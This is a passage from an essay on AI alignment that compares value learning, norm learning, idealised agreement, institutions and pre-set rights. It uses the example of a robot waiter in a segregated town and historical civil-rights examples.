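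Still, the two approaches would fail in different cases. A machine that learned people's values would do better where they privately reject a norm. It would learn, for example, that 14 of the 20 owners want to serve everyone. It could also take account of people whom a norm learner would miss. Suppose 900 white residents each gain 1 from segregation and 100 black residents each lose 50. A machine that added up everyone's preferences would weigh a gain of 900 against a loss of 5,000 and decide against segregation. A machine that learned from sanctions would give little weight to the 100, because they have little power to punish anyone.

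But adding up preferences protects a minority only when its losses outweigh the majority's gains. If each white resident gained 6, their gains would total 5,400, and the machine would support segregation. To avoid this, its designers would have to decide that some preferences, such as a wish to exclude others, should not count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are morally acceptable. Value learning therefore needs a further standard, and norm learning still needs one too.

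### Norms that everyone could accept

A reader of the talk Zhi-Xuan published in 2022 warned that machines that match what society does could be quite regressive. Zhi-Xuan answered that machines should instead aim for what society's members would agree to after deliberating freely and as equals. Black residents would not have accepted the café norm under those conditions, so the robot waiter should not follow it.

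This is a good answer, but it depends mostly on the requirement of equality. Without that requirement, a negotiation can reproduce the injustice. Suppose two groups can share 100 if they cooperate. If neither would get anything without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. But if one group could get 60 without an agreement and the other would get nothing, the solution splits the remaining 40 equally, so the first group gets 80 and the second gets 20. A machine that simulated this negotiation would give the first group 80 even if that group had stolen the 60.

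The reader also asked how real people would reach an agreement. Under majority rule, 60% of the public could decide to exploit the other 40%. If everyone had to agree, the machine would never learn anything, because reasonable people continue to disagree about basic moral questions. The reader thought designers would therefore have to build in some idea of what is obviously wrong, and wondered whether societies had arrived at their norms through deliberation or through power.

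Zhi-Xuan suggested that AI systems could mostly propose changes and point out conflicts between existing rules, while people made the decisions. In the segregated town, for example, an AI system could point out that the constitution promised everyone equal protection of the laws. This would be useful, but the people deciding whether to act on it might be the same ones who upheld the norm.

### Waiting for institutions to act

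Hadfield and her collaborators rely on institutions such as legislatures and courts to change norms. These institutions can reclassify a behaviour without disrupting society's other rules. Their examples include requiring businesses to serve customers of all races. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial segregation in restaurants. A robot waiter that followed the law could have changed its behaviour on the day the act took effect, sooner than some human waiters did.

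Until then, it would have kept turning people away. The wait was long partly because much of the South kept most black citizens from voting, so they had little influence on the institutions that could have helped them. Sit-ins like the one in Greensboro helped bring about the change. Better rules might have taken longer to arrive if everyone had followed the existing ones.

Hadfield and her collaborators count an institution as democratic only if it reflects the equal worth and dignity of all members of the society and those members can shape or control it. The segregated town would fail this test, but a machine could not have learned the test by watching how the town treated people. Hadfield and her collaborators also regard ordinary people's refusal to go along with unlawful government orders as an important defence of democracy.

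### Rights that come before norms

Designers could also choose some rights in advance and forbid an AI system to violate them, whatever norms the people around it enforce. This resembles Shah's proposal because it gives the system a short list of things not to do, but the system doesn't learn the list from the community.

Adding the rights to the norms would not be enough. Let N be the policies that break no norm, as before, and let F be those that violate no right. Usually many policies are in both N and F, and the robot can choose the one that does its job best. In the segregated town, the only policies in both may be useless ones, such as serving nobody. Jackson, Mississippi, did something similar in the 1960s when it closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The robot therefore has to put rights first and choose a policy from F that serves everyone, even though it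 breaks the norm.

Somebody has to write the list of rights, and the people it is meant to restrain may not agree to it. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, but eight countries abstained, including South Africa, whose government had just begun to introduce apartheid. Lists of rights can also be unjust. Many early ones left out women and enslaved people. People therefore need a way to amend the list, though it should probably be harder to change than an ordinary norm.

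The list could include a right to dissent, so that AI systems would not help punish people for peacefully breaking an unjust norm. If machines ran ten of the town's 20 cafés and refused to shun anyone for serving black customers, a human owner who served them would gain $10 a week and lose at most $9. But the machines should still shun a café that sold spoiled food, so somebody would have to decide which violations count as dissent.
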